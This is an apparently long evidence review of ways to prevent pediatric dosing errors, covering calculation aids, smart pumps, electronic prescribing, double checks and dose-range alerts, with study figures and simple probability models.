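In a study of ten Spanish neonatal units, included in the review by Koeck and colleagues, researchers tested the strength of drug solutions prepared in ordinary care. Among 504 preparations they found 6 calculation errors and 266 solutions that were too strong or too weak. The units then trained staff and introduced instructions that required no calculation. Calculation errors disappeared, and the share of inaccurate solutions fell from 53% to 22%. Since calculation errors had been rare, most of the improvement must have come from better measuring and mixing. Removing the arithmetic probably helps more in an emergency, when staff are hurried and the drugs are unfamiliar.

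In the Spanish app trial, the researchers told each nurse the child's weight, so the results give little evidence about the effect of wrong inputs. A wrong input would also make the answer wrong when a language model uses a calculation tool.

### Standard concentrations and linked pumps

Hospitals can also simplify the calculation by changing the drug solution. Many intensive care units used to mix each child's infusion by the "rule of six". Staff multiplied the child's weight in kilograms by six and added that many milligrams of the drug to 100 mL of fluid. Running the pump at 1 mL an hour then delivered 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. The rule made the pump rate easy to work out, but staff had to prepare a different mixture for each child, with 48 mg of the drug for an 8 kg child and 54 mg for a 9 kg child.

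Howlett, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Technology on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Intensive Care*, studied a Dublin unit that replaced these individual mixtures with a few standard strengths for each of four weight bands. The unit also introduced smart pumps, which contain a library of drugs and dose limits and convert the prescribed dose into an infusion rate. The share of infusion orders with an error fell from 29.0% to 14.6% while doctors still wrote prescriptions by hand. It fell to 8.4% after the unit introduced electronic prescribing, although this further fall could be due to chance.

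Many of the errors that disappeared were minor. Doctors had to write a line stating what dose a given pump rate would deliver, and they often got the units wrong, for example by writing "mL" instead of "mL/hour". The new pumps made this line unnecessary, yet it still accounted for most of the errors in the months after the change, presumably because doctors kept writing it out of habit. The line disappeared only when electronic orders replaced paper ones. The study had no control group, so other changes in the unit may have contributed to the drop in errors.

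With a smart pump, a nurse still has to type in the order. *Evaluation of the Effect of Smart Pump Interoperability on Infusion Errors* (VanHorn, Harris and colleagues, 2024) studied a children's hospital in Kentucky that linked its pumps to the electronic record so that orders went to the pump automatically. It compared six months before the change with six months after. The main measure was how often someone tried to program a dose far enough above the hospital's limit to risk harm. This happened 1,731 times in about 144,000 infusions before the link and 295 times in about 165,000 afterwards, a fall from 12.0 to 1.8 per 1,000. Decimal point errors that staff caught before the infusion began fell from 74 to 12.

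These are large reductions in the kind of slip that causes tenfold errors. But the counts come mainly from the pumps' own logs, which record a dose only if it exceeds a limit, so they would miss a wrong dose within the limits. If the doctor's order is wrong, as it was in the Septra case, a linked pump still receives the wrong order. The first period also included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when staff shortages may have raised the error rate.

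### Electronic prescribing in Sydney

The results are less encouraging when a hospital computerises prescribing as a whole. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the change from paper charts at a children's hospital in Sydney in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*. They used a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch to the new system one after another in random order, so that researchers can compare wards that have switched with wards still waiting. Pharmacists from outside the hospital reviewed 35,260 orders, including a sample from a year later.

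The table gives the change in error rates compared with paper charts, as estimated by Westbrook and colleagues.

| Type of error | First 70 days | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| All prescribing errors | No clear change | 36% fewer |
| Potentially harmful errors | 62% more | No clear change |
| Wrong dose | 22% more | 21% fewer |
| Wrong route | 65% more | 56% fewer |
| Wrong frequency | No clear change | 53% fewer |
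| Duplicate drug therapy | 82% more | 48% more |

The early rise in potentially harmful errors is a serious warning, though its size is uncertain. The raw rate rose by about a third, from 3.7 to 4.9 per 100 orders, while the 62% figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for ward, changes over time and the children's ages. Staff had completed compulsory training, but in interviews many described difficulties with the new system in the first weeks. They also had to use paper and electronic charts side by side.

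The results after a year were better, but the evidence is weaker because this part of the study was a simple before-and-after comparison. Total errors had fallen by 36%, while potentially harmful ones were back at about their old level, which suggests that the system mainly prevented milder mistakes. Dose errors fell less than errors of route or frequency and remained the most common type. During the trial itself, the researchers found 21 children whom prescribing errors had probably or possibly harmed, and 15 of them had received a wrong dose.

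The Sydney system included dosage calculators and dose limits, so providing a calculator was evidently not enough to solve the problem. A hospital in Zurich had a similar experience when it switched to electronic prescribing. Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues (2023) found in *Prescribing errors in children* that potentially harmful errors there fell from 18.4 to 10.5 per 100 prescriptions, largely because fewer prescriptions lacked necessary information. Dosing errors barely changed, from 5.6 per 100 before the switch to 5.2 after. Doctors already had access to PEDeDose, the Swiss dosing program, and the new system made prescriptions more complete and legible but did not check doses automatically.

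Advocates of removing the calculation can fairly reply that these hospitals had not removed it. In the app trials, participants had the calculator in front of them and a specific reason to use it, but on an ordinary ward, a doctor can type in a dose from memory.

### Errors that software creates

Software also makes new kinds of mistake possible. In the Dublin unit, 31 of the 113 prescribing errors found a year after it introduced electronic prescribing could not have happened on paper. One doctor needed a vasopressin infusion with 5 units in 50 mL and picked the one with 50 units in 50 mL, which was ten times too strong, although nobody had calculated anything. Two newborns had morphine orders with a dose range meant for older children. In another case the correct dose was 7.75 mg, but the software's rounding settings did not allow it.

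Several errors came from text the software had filled in. When doctors chose a standard order and changed the route, the old instructions sometimes stayed, so an order for an oral drug came with directions for giving it into a vein. Howlett and colleagues judged none of the software-related errors to be clinically significant. But the unit's overall error rate was almost the same, at 10.2% of orders before the changes and 9.8% after. The software had eliminated some kinds of error, while others became more common.

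Duplicate orders increased in both Dublin and Sydney. Doctors using the computer sometimes entered a corrected order and forgot to stop the original, leaving both active, whereas on paper they could cross out the original and write the new one beside it. Staff in Sydney also reported choosing the wrong item from drop-down menus, a concern that emerged about six months after the switch, when the initial problems had faded.

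The linked pumps in Kentucky also had problems. Anaesthetists sometimes selected the children's drug library instead of the anaesthesia library. The children's library uses milligrams per kilogram per hour for propofol, an anaesthetic, while the anaesthesia library uses micrograms per kilogram per minute, so the pump ran at the wrong rate. In other cases, the pump went back to an old dose when a nurse replaced an infusion, because nobody had recorded later adjustments in the electronic record.

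Hospitals can fix many of these faults once they know about them. For example, the Dublin unit created separate morphine orders for newborns and older children. But someone has to keep looking for errors after the system is installed, which is easy to neglect if everyone believes the computer has solved the problem.

### Combining safeguards

Each measure leaves some errors, so it makes sense to use several. *Interventions to reduce pediatric prescribing errors in professional healthcare settings* (Koeck, Young and Kontny, 2021) reviewed 70 interventions against weight-based prescribing errors and concluded that bundles of measures worked best. It recommends combining technical changes, such as electronic prescribing, with administrative ones, such as advice from an expert.

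It is hard to tell which parts of a bundle are useful. The companion review by Koeck and colleagues includes a study of an American children's hospital that introduced smart pumps, barcode scanning, better communication equipment, safety audits and independent double checks for high-risk drugs. Harmful medication errors fell from 85 in the worst quarter to 22 in the last quarter of the study. The hospital had good reason to keep the whole bundle, but its results cannot show how much the double checks contributed, or whether the pumps and scanners would have done as well without them.

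## The case for a second, independent check

Double checks, which were part of that bundle, are among the most common safeguards for children's medicines. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. In 78% of them, two people had to check every medicine before a child received it. Double checks are attractive because they need no new equipment and a second person can in principle catch an error at any step, from an out-of-date weight to the wrong ampoule.

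The argument in ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, a newsletter article from 2019, is numerical. Studies have found that independent double checks catch up to 95% of errors. If 10% of doses are wrong and a check catches 95% of those, the share that remains is:

10% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5%

If a second, independent check catches 95% of errors, it cuts the rate of wrong doses from one in 10 to one in 200. Few safeguards are claimed to reduce errors twentyfold, so it matters whether the 95% figure is right.

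### Where the 95% comes from

The figure comes from pharmacies. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column for Canadian hospital pharmacists, reprints an older ISMP article that cites two pieces of research for it. Campbell and Facchinetti monitored dispensing errors and the errors that checkers missed, and the psychologist Anthony Grasha and colleagues studied how pharmacists verify prescriptions. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) gives a range of 93 to 97% for experiments in which researchers planted errors in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts. It also reports that pharmacists found errors in 4.2% of the 5,700 finished prescriptions they spot-checked.

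The pharmacy results are good, but they don't show that nurses catch 95% of errors at a child's bedside. Pharmacists checking a filled prescription mostly compare a product with an order, and they do it all day. A nurse may have to leave another patient, calculate a dose from the child's weight and judge whether a syringe holds the right amount.

Some of the benefit may also come from checking again, even if the same person does it. According to Pharmacy Times' *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (2002), Grasha's pharmacists also checked their own work, and each further check found 95% of the errors that the previous one had missed. They did better after a break or a change of task. But Grasha found that people spot other people's mistakes better than their own.

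Detection rates were much lower in the other studies that ISMP lists. A second person caught 58% of drug errors in a study of anaesthesia. In a simulation of chemotherapy, nurses who used one checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, and in a simulation of sepsis care, pairs of nurses caught 33% of dosing errors. A check that catches 33% of errors cuts a 10% error rate to 6.7%, which is still far above 0.5%.

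### Independent and primed checks

Defenders of double checks can reply that many of those checks were badly done. In a primed check, unlike an independent one, the first person gives the answer away, for example by holding up a syringe and saying, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects to see 5 units. People tend to notice what fits an expectation and overlook what doesn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

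Suppose a nurse has drawn up 0.8 mL of epinephrine for the 8 kg child, but from the stronger ampoule. If the nurse asks a colleague to confirm 0.8 mL, the colleague sees 0.8 mL in the syringe and agrees. A colleague who calculated the volume from the order, the child's weight and the label on the ampoule would get 0.08 mL, and the two answers would differ. Similarly, one of the medication safety officers surveyed by Halligan and colleagues said that nurses tend to ask a colleague to check "this morphine", when the safe question is "what is this?"

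An independent check can still fail when the two results are compared. The ISMP article in *Double-Checking* describes a pharmacist who correctly calculated 0.068 mL of interferon for an infant but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist redid the calculation and also got 0.068, but then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068 because that was the number they expected to see. Software that compared the two numbers would have caught this tenfold error.

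Hospitals often don't explain to staff what independence means. Of the English policies, 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% explained how to do one or why it matters. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter of staff regarded independence as essential, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

### How many errors two checkers miss

Let d1 be the share of errors that one checker catches and d2 the share that the other catches. The first misses 1 − d1 of the errors. If the second is just as good at catching these as any others, the share that both miss is:

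(1 − d1)(1 − d2)

Two people who check independently and each catch 90% of errors would together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of correct doses and a flag from either one stops the dose, the pair stops almost 10% of correct doses.

The formula holds only if one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's. Otherwise, the second factor has to be the share of errors that the second checker misses *among those the first has already missed*, and this is usually larger. When both checkers catch the same share d, the errors that both miss come to:

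(1 − d)² + ρ × d(1 − d)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people miss exactly the same errors. For two people who each catch 90% of errors, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint misses from 1% to 2.8%. At a correlation of 1, joint misses reach 10% and the second person adds nothing. The same correlation increases joint misses proportionally less for weaker checkers, who also gain proportionally less from an independent second check. If each catches 60%, a correlation of 0.2 raises joint misses from 16% to 21%.

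ISMP distinguishes two kinds of error. An endogenous error arises in one person's head, such as a slip in multiplication, and a colleague who redoes the sum is unlikely to make the same slip. An exogenous error comes from the surroundings, such as a confusing label or a screen that barely shows the decimal point. The colleague reads the same confusing label, so a second check is much less likely to help. Shared errors cause the same problem for independent checks in radiotherapy and for language models that check one another.

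### What the early studies found

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested double-checking with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses, who looked after a simulated adult with sepsis. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. One group gave insulin, for which hospital policy required a double check, and the other gave midazolam, a sedative that did not require one.

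All 21 pairs in the double-check group noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check group. The weight-based dosing error, the kind that matters most for children, was much harder to spot. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught it, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in the other group. The double check probably helped, although the samples were small enough for the difference in dose errors to be due to chance, and nurses may be warier of insulin than of midazolam whatever the policy requires. Even so, two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the dose error. In some pairs, one nurse had doubts and the other explained them away.

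The following year, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 13 hospital studies its search found. Of the three it rated as good, only two tested whether double checks reduced errors. One was the trial by Douglass and colleagues. The other, from Finland, followed 1,058 administrations to adults and found that double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. The checks were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the doses may have contributed.

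The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 administrations on geriatric wards in Australia. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 with single checks to 2.12 with double checks. Those rates are very low because the researchers relied partly on staff to report their own errors. In a trial of insulin injections, staff reported errors anonymously in the double-check group, while researchers looked for them in patients' records in the single-check group. This would have made double checks look better than they were. Even so, the difference could have been due to chance once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors, and that no study had measured harm to patients.

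ISMP disagreed. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that seven of the 13 studies tested for an effect and that all seven favoured double checks. If double checks made no difference, the chance of all seven favouring them would be 1 in 128. But this calculation assumes that each study was equally likely to err in either direction, and the insulin trial's design favoured double checks. ISMP also counted generously. In one of the seven, a study of 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 when they single-checked. Another compared four reported errors with five.

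The review also describes a study in which observers at a British children's hospital watched 2,000 drug administrations and recorded which steps each pair of nurses double-checked. The nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. They may have skipped this check so often because the calculation takes the most effort to repeat.

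### 5,140 doses in Sydney

Johanna Westbrook, who led the study of electronic prescribing in Sydney, has since become the best-known critic of compulsory double checks. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) draws mainly on two studies by the same research group. Westbrook also co-wrote Koyama's review, so much of the critical evidence comes from one team.

In one of the two studies, observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, and its policy explained in detail how to do one, with a flowchart. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

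Doses with a double check had about as many errors (72 per 100) as those without one (71 per 100). Both rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. After adjusting for differences between nurses and patients, they estimated 11% lower odds of an error with a double check, but the true figure could be anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher. The range is wide because only 231 doses went without a full check. The study gives good evidence that primed checks bring no large benefit, but it included so few independent checks that it gives almost no evidence about them.

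The results were different where the hospital left the decision to the nurse. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and these had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. Dose errors accounted for most of the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for these checks more often, so they may have asked when they were unsure and a colleague's attention was most useful. But the nurses who asked may instead have been more careful, and an observational study can't show which explanation is right.

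Each check also took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital. A child may also have to wait for pain relief while the first nurse looks for a colleague.

A double check may fail even when nurses check the step that contains the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made while ordering or preparing a drug and could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step and approved it.

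### The 2026 trial

Perhaps independent checks worked well but nurses weren't doing them. Westbrook's team tested this in a simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, with two nurses in each of 41 two-hour sessions. The nurses gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers hid errors in the sets, which gave the nurses 640 opportunities to catch one over 1,160 administrations.

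Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher in relative terms with double checks, with a plausible range of 1 to 21%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Double checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

ISMP's 95% is the share of remaining errors that an added check removes. In the trial, the equivalent figure was about a third, since one nurse missed 33.7% of the errors and two missed 22.3%. At that rate, an error rate of 10% after the first nurse's check would fall to 6.6%.

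Two independent checkers should have done better than that. If each caught 66.3% of the errors, together they would miss 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337) and catch 88.6%. The table makes the same comparison for nurses with different amounts of experience. Its last column applies the formula, assuming that both nurses in a pair are equally good.

| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses | Two nurses if misses were independent |
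|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Most of the shortfall comes from early-career nurses. Experienced nurses caught nearly as many errors as the formula predicts, and the remaining gap is within the margin of uncertainty. Early-career nurses caught far fewer than it predicts. They caught slightly fewer with a double check than alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

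### Why two nurses did not catch more

Westbrook's main explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it. A nurse who knows that a colleague will check the dose may look less carefully, usually without meaning to. The trial tested for this by comparing how well nurses did alone and as the first of two checkers. The early-career nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they were alone. Westbrook also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error in pairs than by themselves. This figure presumably refers to the individual nurse, while the 77.7% is for the pair, which would explain why it seems to contradict the main result.

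Experiments outside hospitals have found the same tendency. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that pairs in two aviation studies caught no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulations of a chemical plant, people verified fewer of an automated system's decisions when they had a partner. In one of these studies, the two partners together verified no more decisions than one person working alone.

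Loafing alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If each nurse's detection rate fell by 10%, from 66.3% to 59.7%, two independent checkers would still catch 84% of errors. If the early-career nurses' rate fell by the reported amount, the first checker caught about 58% of errors. The pair caught 67%, so the second checker found only around a fifth of the errors the first had missed.

Another likely cause is that some errors are harder to see. Suppose any nurse had a 95% chance of catching each of the easier half of the planted errors and a 37.6% chance of catching each of the harder half. A single nurse would catch 66.3% on average, as in the trial. Two nurses working separately and with full effort would catch 99.8% of the easy errors but only 61% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. The formula overestimates the benefit because it treats every error as equally difficult. If loafing also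 made each nurse 10% less likely to catch an error, the pair would catch 77%, almost exactly the observed figure. The split between easy and hard errors is invented, so the close match is a coincidence, but the example shows that the two causes together are large enough to explain the result.

Deference might also help explain why early-career nurses gained nothing from a partner. The formula counts an error as caught if either person notices it, but a junior nurse may notice something and say nothing, or accept a senior colleague's reassurance, as some did in the trial by Douglass and colleagues.

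The 88.6% is therefore a benchmark for what independence would achieve, and a real ward might never reach it. It is also uncertain, because it is calculated from a single-check rate that could plausibly be anywhere from 60.9% to 71.4%. Those limits predict a rate of 85 to 92% for two nurses, while the observed rate is plausibly no higher than 82%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The difference between experienced and early-career nurses was measured in smaller groups and needs to be replicated. Nurses in a simulation also know that researchers are watching. Both single and double checks may catch a smaller share of errors on a ward, where dangerous errors are much rarer and interruptions more frequent.

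### Keeping the check for a few high-risk drugs

ISMP agrees with much of this criticism. It wants hospitals to reserve double checks for a few tasks, such as giving opioids, insulin, heparin or chemotherapy into a vein, and to do them properly. It does not recommend them for all children, or even for all high-alert drugs, its term for those most likely to cause serious harm when something goes wrong. It reasons that staff who must check everything soon stop checking carefully. By ISMP's standard, most of the English policies require far too many checks, and the Sydney study tested a version of double-checking that ISMP would not defend.

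ISMP also advises hospitals to decide what a check should catch. In one of its examples, the doctor, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated a cancer patient's body surface area, but nobody has verified that the drug is due on that day of the treatment plan. Calculating the surface area again would add little, but checking the date could prevent a serious error.

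Precise instructions help too. In the chemotherapy simulation, the nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with the old checklist and 80% with a new one that told them to compare the patient's wristband with the drug label. The new checklist also included a general reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but with either checklist, the nurses caught none of the 30 errors in which the order itself was clinically wrong. They were good at comparing two numbers but poor at questioning whether either was appropriate, and the same weakness let the Septra order through.

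The 2026 trial gives the selective approach some support. Experienced nurses missed 17.5% of errors with a second checker and 36.8% without one. Spending five minutes on a second check is reasonable when an infant is being given intravenous morphine, but it is a poor use of time for a vitamin.

However, there is little direct evidence that selective checks work in practice, and one study suggests they may be unnecessary. Westbrook cites a 2024 American study of a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs, the drugs for which ISMP would keep them. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the researchers saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring about the average child, but double checks are meant to prevent rare disasters, and a small increase in those could easily go unnoticed in one unit.

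Doing the check properly may also be harder than ISMP's advice implies. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with a drug class that ISMP singles out, staff typically performed one of the seven items in the double check, and fewer than half checked the dose. The nurses in Westbrook's trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. A review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse as obstacles. Requiring fewer checks would ease some of these problems, but would not by itself make the remaining checks independent.

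Westbrook wants hospitals to drop the general requirement for double checks and let nurses decide when they need a colleague. ISMP would also abolish most routine double checks, but would still require them for the most dangerous drugs. The Sydney results for optional checks favour trusting the nurse, but a nurse who has confidently misread a decimal point has no reason to ask for a check. In England, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) sets out a plan to test whether hospitals can feasibly withdraw unnecessary double checks.

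## The case for warning when a dose is out of range

A double check takes a second nurse away from other patients, so a hospital can do it for only some doses. Software can check every order, provided it has limits to compare the dose with. It only has to detect doses that are very unlikely to be right, which is easier than working out the right dose for the child and may be enough to stop the worst errors.

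### From stored rule to alert

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began installing such a system on its children's wards in 2007, as Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues (2011) describe in *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children*. Each stored rule links a dose and a route to circumstances such as the child's age, weight and kidney function, the ward, and the condition being treated. For example, a newborn with meningitis in intensive care gets 100 mg of the antibiotic ampicillin per kilogram every eight hours during the first week of life, and 75 mg/kg every six hours after that. A small child who has just had a liver transplant gets 50 mg/kg every six hours.

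Suppose a five-day-old baby with meningitis weighs 3 kg. The software finds the matching rule, multiplies 100 by 3 and suggests 300 mg. The doctor can accept this or type a different dose. If the doctor types 3,000 mg, the software compares that with the smallest and largest doses in any of its ampicillin rules and displays an alert because it is too large.

A hard stop blocks the order, while doctors can often override a soft stop with a single click. Duke chose a soft stop that doctors can override only by retyping the unusual dose exactly. Ferranti and colleagues preferred this to asking for a reason. A doctor with a good reason to exceed the limit may still mistype the dose, and a typed reason would not reveal the mistake.

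The comparison misses some errors. If a child should get 50 mg/kg of a drug after a transplant and the doctor orders 100 mg/kg, the order is still within the drug's overall range because 100 mg/kg is the right dose for meningitis. The software also can't check the dose of a drug if the hospital has no rule for it.

### Why tenfold errors suit this check

Dose-range alerts should work best on tenfold errors. If the highest dose that a rule permits is less than ten times the lowest, a tenfold error in a permitted dose always falls outside the range. Even the lowest dose becomes too high when multiplied by ten, and even the highest becomes too low when divided by ten. The rule doesn't have to be precise, as long as the range is not too wide. The old guideline range for repeat doses of epinephrine, 0.01 to 0.1 mg/kg, was just wide enough for a tenfold overdose to pass, because ten times the lowest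 dose was still permitted.

The software also avoids several weaknesses of the other safeguards. It runs automatically, whereas someone has to remember to open a dosing app, and it isn't prone to the errors people make when they defer to a senior colleague or see the number they expect to see. But it normally checks the order, so it cannot detect the error when a nurse draws up the right volume from the wrong ampoule.

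Checking one more order takes almost no effort, but writing and maintaining the rules takes a lot of work. Duke asked 15 pediatric pharmacists to define them. By 2009 the hospital had more than 2,300 rules for 375 drugs, and it reviewed them every two years. Healthcare Innovation reports that Phoenix Children's Hospital found no ready-made product that would fit easily into its records system, so its staff built their own.

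An electronic prescribing system may not give a hospital useful warnings. Fox and colleagues surveyed British hospitals that prescribed electronically for children, using a standard set of erroneous orders that were all likely to cause harm if they reached a patient. Doctors could have prescribed 90.7% of these orders.

### Two hospitals, before and after

An American study of children's intensive care gives the most encouraging results. *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (Balasuriya, Vyles and colleagues, 2017) compared doctors' responses before and after a hospital replaced its basic alerts with an improved system. The share of orders that triggered an alert rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. Before the change, all alerts were soft stops, and doctors submitted 27 of 30 orders unchanged. Afterwards, about a third of the alerts were hard stops.

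| Doctor's response | Soft stops before | Soft stops after | Hard stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the dose | 10% | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| Cancelled the order | 0% | 9.5% | 64% |
| Submitted it unaltered | 90% | 65.7% | 7.4% |

These figures imply that alerts led to a changed or cancelled order about 3 times in every 10,000 orders before and about 180 times after. The increase is very large, even allowing for there being only 30 alerts in the first period. Some doctors evidently got past the hard stops, since they submitted 7.4% of those orders as written. The changed orders were not necessarily corrected errors, because some doctors may have lowered a correct dose as the quickest way to clear the alert.

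In a study at a regional children's hospital, researchers linked dose-range software to a children's formulary (a reference book of drugs and doses) and added it to the existing prescribing system on all wards except intensive care. They found overdoses in 12 of 847 prescriptions (1.4%) before the change and 9 of 684 (1.3%) afterwards, which is no detectable improvement. But with only 21 errors in total, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 60% to a doubling. The overdoses that staff reported tended to be less harmful after the change, as one would expect if the alerts stopped the largest errors and let smaller ones through. However, the researchers had only 60 such reports to compare, and staff decide for themselves what to report.

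The two results are compatible, because the first study measured how doctors responded to alerts and the second measured how many overdoses remained. Doctors can change many orders without preventing many errors if most of those orders were already acceptable.

### Errors in the rules

A hospital that buys its dosing rules from a supplier depends on their accuracy. *Pediatric Drug-Dosing Rules* (Kirkendall, 2012) audited a commercial set that Cincinnati Children's Hospital used. It checked 750 rules, which set five limits, such as the largest single dose and the number of doses per day, for each of 30 medicines in each of five age groups. It compared each rule with the most common recommendation among five reference works that doctors use.

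Only 413 of the 750 rules (55.1%) agreed with the standard. Rules for the number of doses per day agreed most often, at 65 to 70%, while those for the amount of drug agreed less than half the time. When each rule is weighted by the number of days in childhood it covers, 15.2% of the rules would have produced too few alerts and 14.1% too many. For another 6.9%, the reference works gave a limit but the commercial set had none.

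Kirkendall's audit was strict in requiring an exact match, so even a trivial difference counted as a failure. Two of the three groups of medicines were in the sample because they triggered the most alerts or because doctors overrode their alerts most often, and such drugs are likely to have worse rules than average. But the audit was lenient in counting a match whenever neither the supplier nor the reference works had a rule, which accounted for 37 of the 55 matches for newborns among the commonly prescribed drugs. The audit is also from 2012 and covers one supplier.

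Kirkendall suspects that suppliers keep to approved doses to limit their legal liability. This is a particular problem in children's medicine, where half to three quarters of drugs lack enough pediatric information on the label. Doctors therefore routinely prescribe doses that are normal in practice but absent from the approved label, and the software flags them. During seven months in 2011, the Cincinnati hospital recorded about 1.3 million drug orders and 1.8 million alerts of all kinds.

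### Alerts about the weight

A correct rule still gives the wrong answer if the weight is wrong, so Duke's system checks the weight before using it. It won't accept a drug order until someone has entered a weight for dosing. It warns if that weight is below the 3rd or above the 97th percentile for children of that age, or if it differs from the previous weight by more than about 10%. If a child's weight changes after a doctor has ordered a drug, the system issues a reminder to adjust the dose.

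These checks can catch a mix-up of pounds and kilograms that a pharmacist might miss, because the software compares the weight with the child's age. If the 8 kg baby has been weighed before, a mistaken entry of 17.6 kg is also 120% higher than the previous weight. Other hospitals use similar checks. Providence's *Proposed Alerts/Best Practices Advisory (BPA) for Actual Weights in Kilograms Weight Source* describes existing alerts for implausible weights and sudden changes, and proposes another for when staff have estimated the weight or asked a parent instead of weighing the child.

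The percentile check produces many false alarms because, by definition, about 6% of children are below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th. If one recorded weight in 1,000 is badly wrong and the check catches all of them, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. The share is probably even lower in a children's hospital, where many patients have illnesses that stunt their growth. The check for sudden changes is more selective, at least in children who are not growing fast.

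Weight errors that lead to dosing errors appear to be rare. Hagedorn, Kirkendall and Kouril (2017), in *Assessing frequency and risk of weight entry errors in pediatrics*, searched electronic records for them and found few, with errors most likely to occur in urgent and emergency care. Missing weights may be the more common problem. In *To What Extent Do Pediatricians Accept Computer-Based Dosing Suggestions?*, a study of a system that suggested doses, the weight was missing 31.3% of the time. Software cannot apply a limit per kilogram without it.

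### How many alarms are real

Even with good rules and correct weights, most alarms may be false because most orders are right. In the earlier example, 1% of doses were wrong, and the check caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of correct doses, so only about 15% of alarms were real. The table shows how that share changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming 10,000 orders, 100 of them wrong, and a check that catches 90 of those.

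| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

As a rule of thumb, half the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate is about equal to the error rate. If only one order in 100 is wrong, that means a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so a rate of 5% is five times too high.

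In the best measurement from a real children's hospital, alerts performed worse than in this example. Stultz, Porter and Nahata (2014), in *Sensitivity and specificity of dosing alerts for dosing errors*, examined all 47,181 inpatient orders from one month and found dosing errors in 257 (0.54%). The alerts flagged 60.3% of the errors and 3.8% of the orders without errors, and 8.0% of the alerts were for real errors. There were about 1,940 alerts, of which 155 flagged errors, and another 102 errors triggered no alert.

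Doctors had overridden the alert on every flagged error in the study. This may be weaker evidence about the doctors than it seems, because the study presumably didn't count an order as an error if a doctor corrected it after seeing the alert. The children received the drug in 40.6% of these cases, so the rest were stopped at a later step.

In that hospital, catching more errors would hardly have made the alarms more believable. Even if the software had caught every error, only 12 or 13% of its alarms would have been real. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would have made about 15% of them real, with no more errors caught.

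The simplest way to cut false alarms is to widen the limits, but then the software misses more errors. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg/kg, and 5% of children have a condition that calls for 20 mg/kg. Among 10,000 orders, 100 are wrong, all for children who should get the usual dose. Of these, 80 are for twice the correct dose and 20 are for ten times the correct dose. With a limit of 30 mg/kg, the software flags only the 20 tenfold errors, so it raises no false alarms but misses 80% of the errors. With a limit of 15 mg/kg, it catches all 100 errors but also flags 500 correct orders for children who need the higher dose, so only 17% of its alarms are real.

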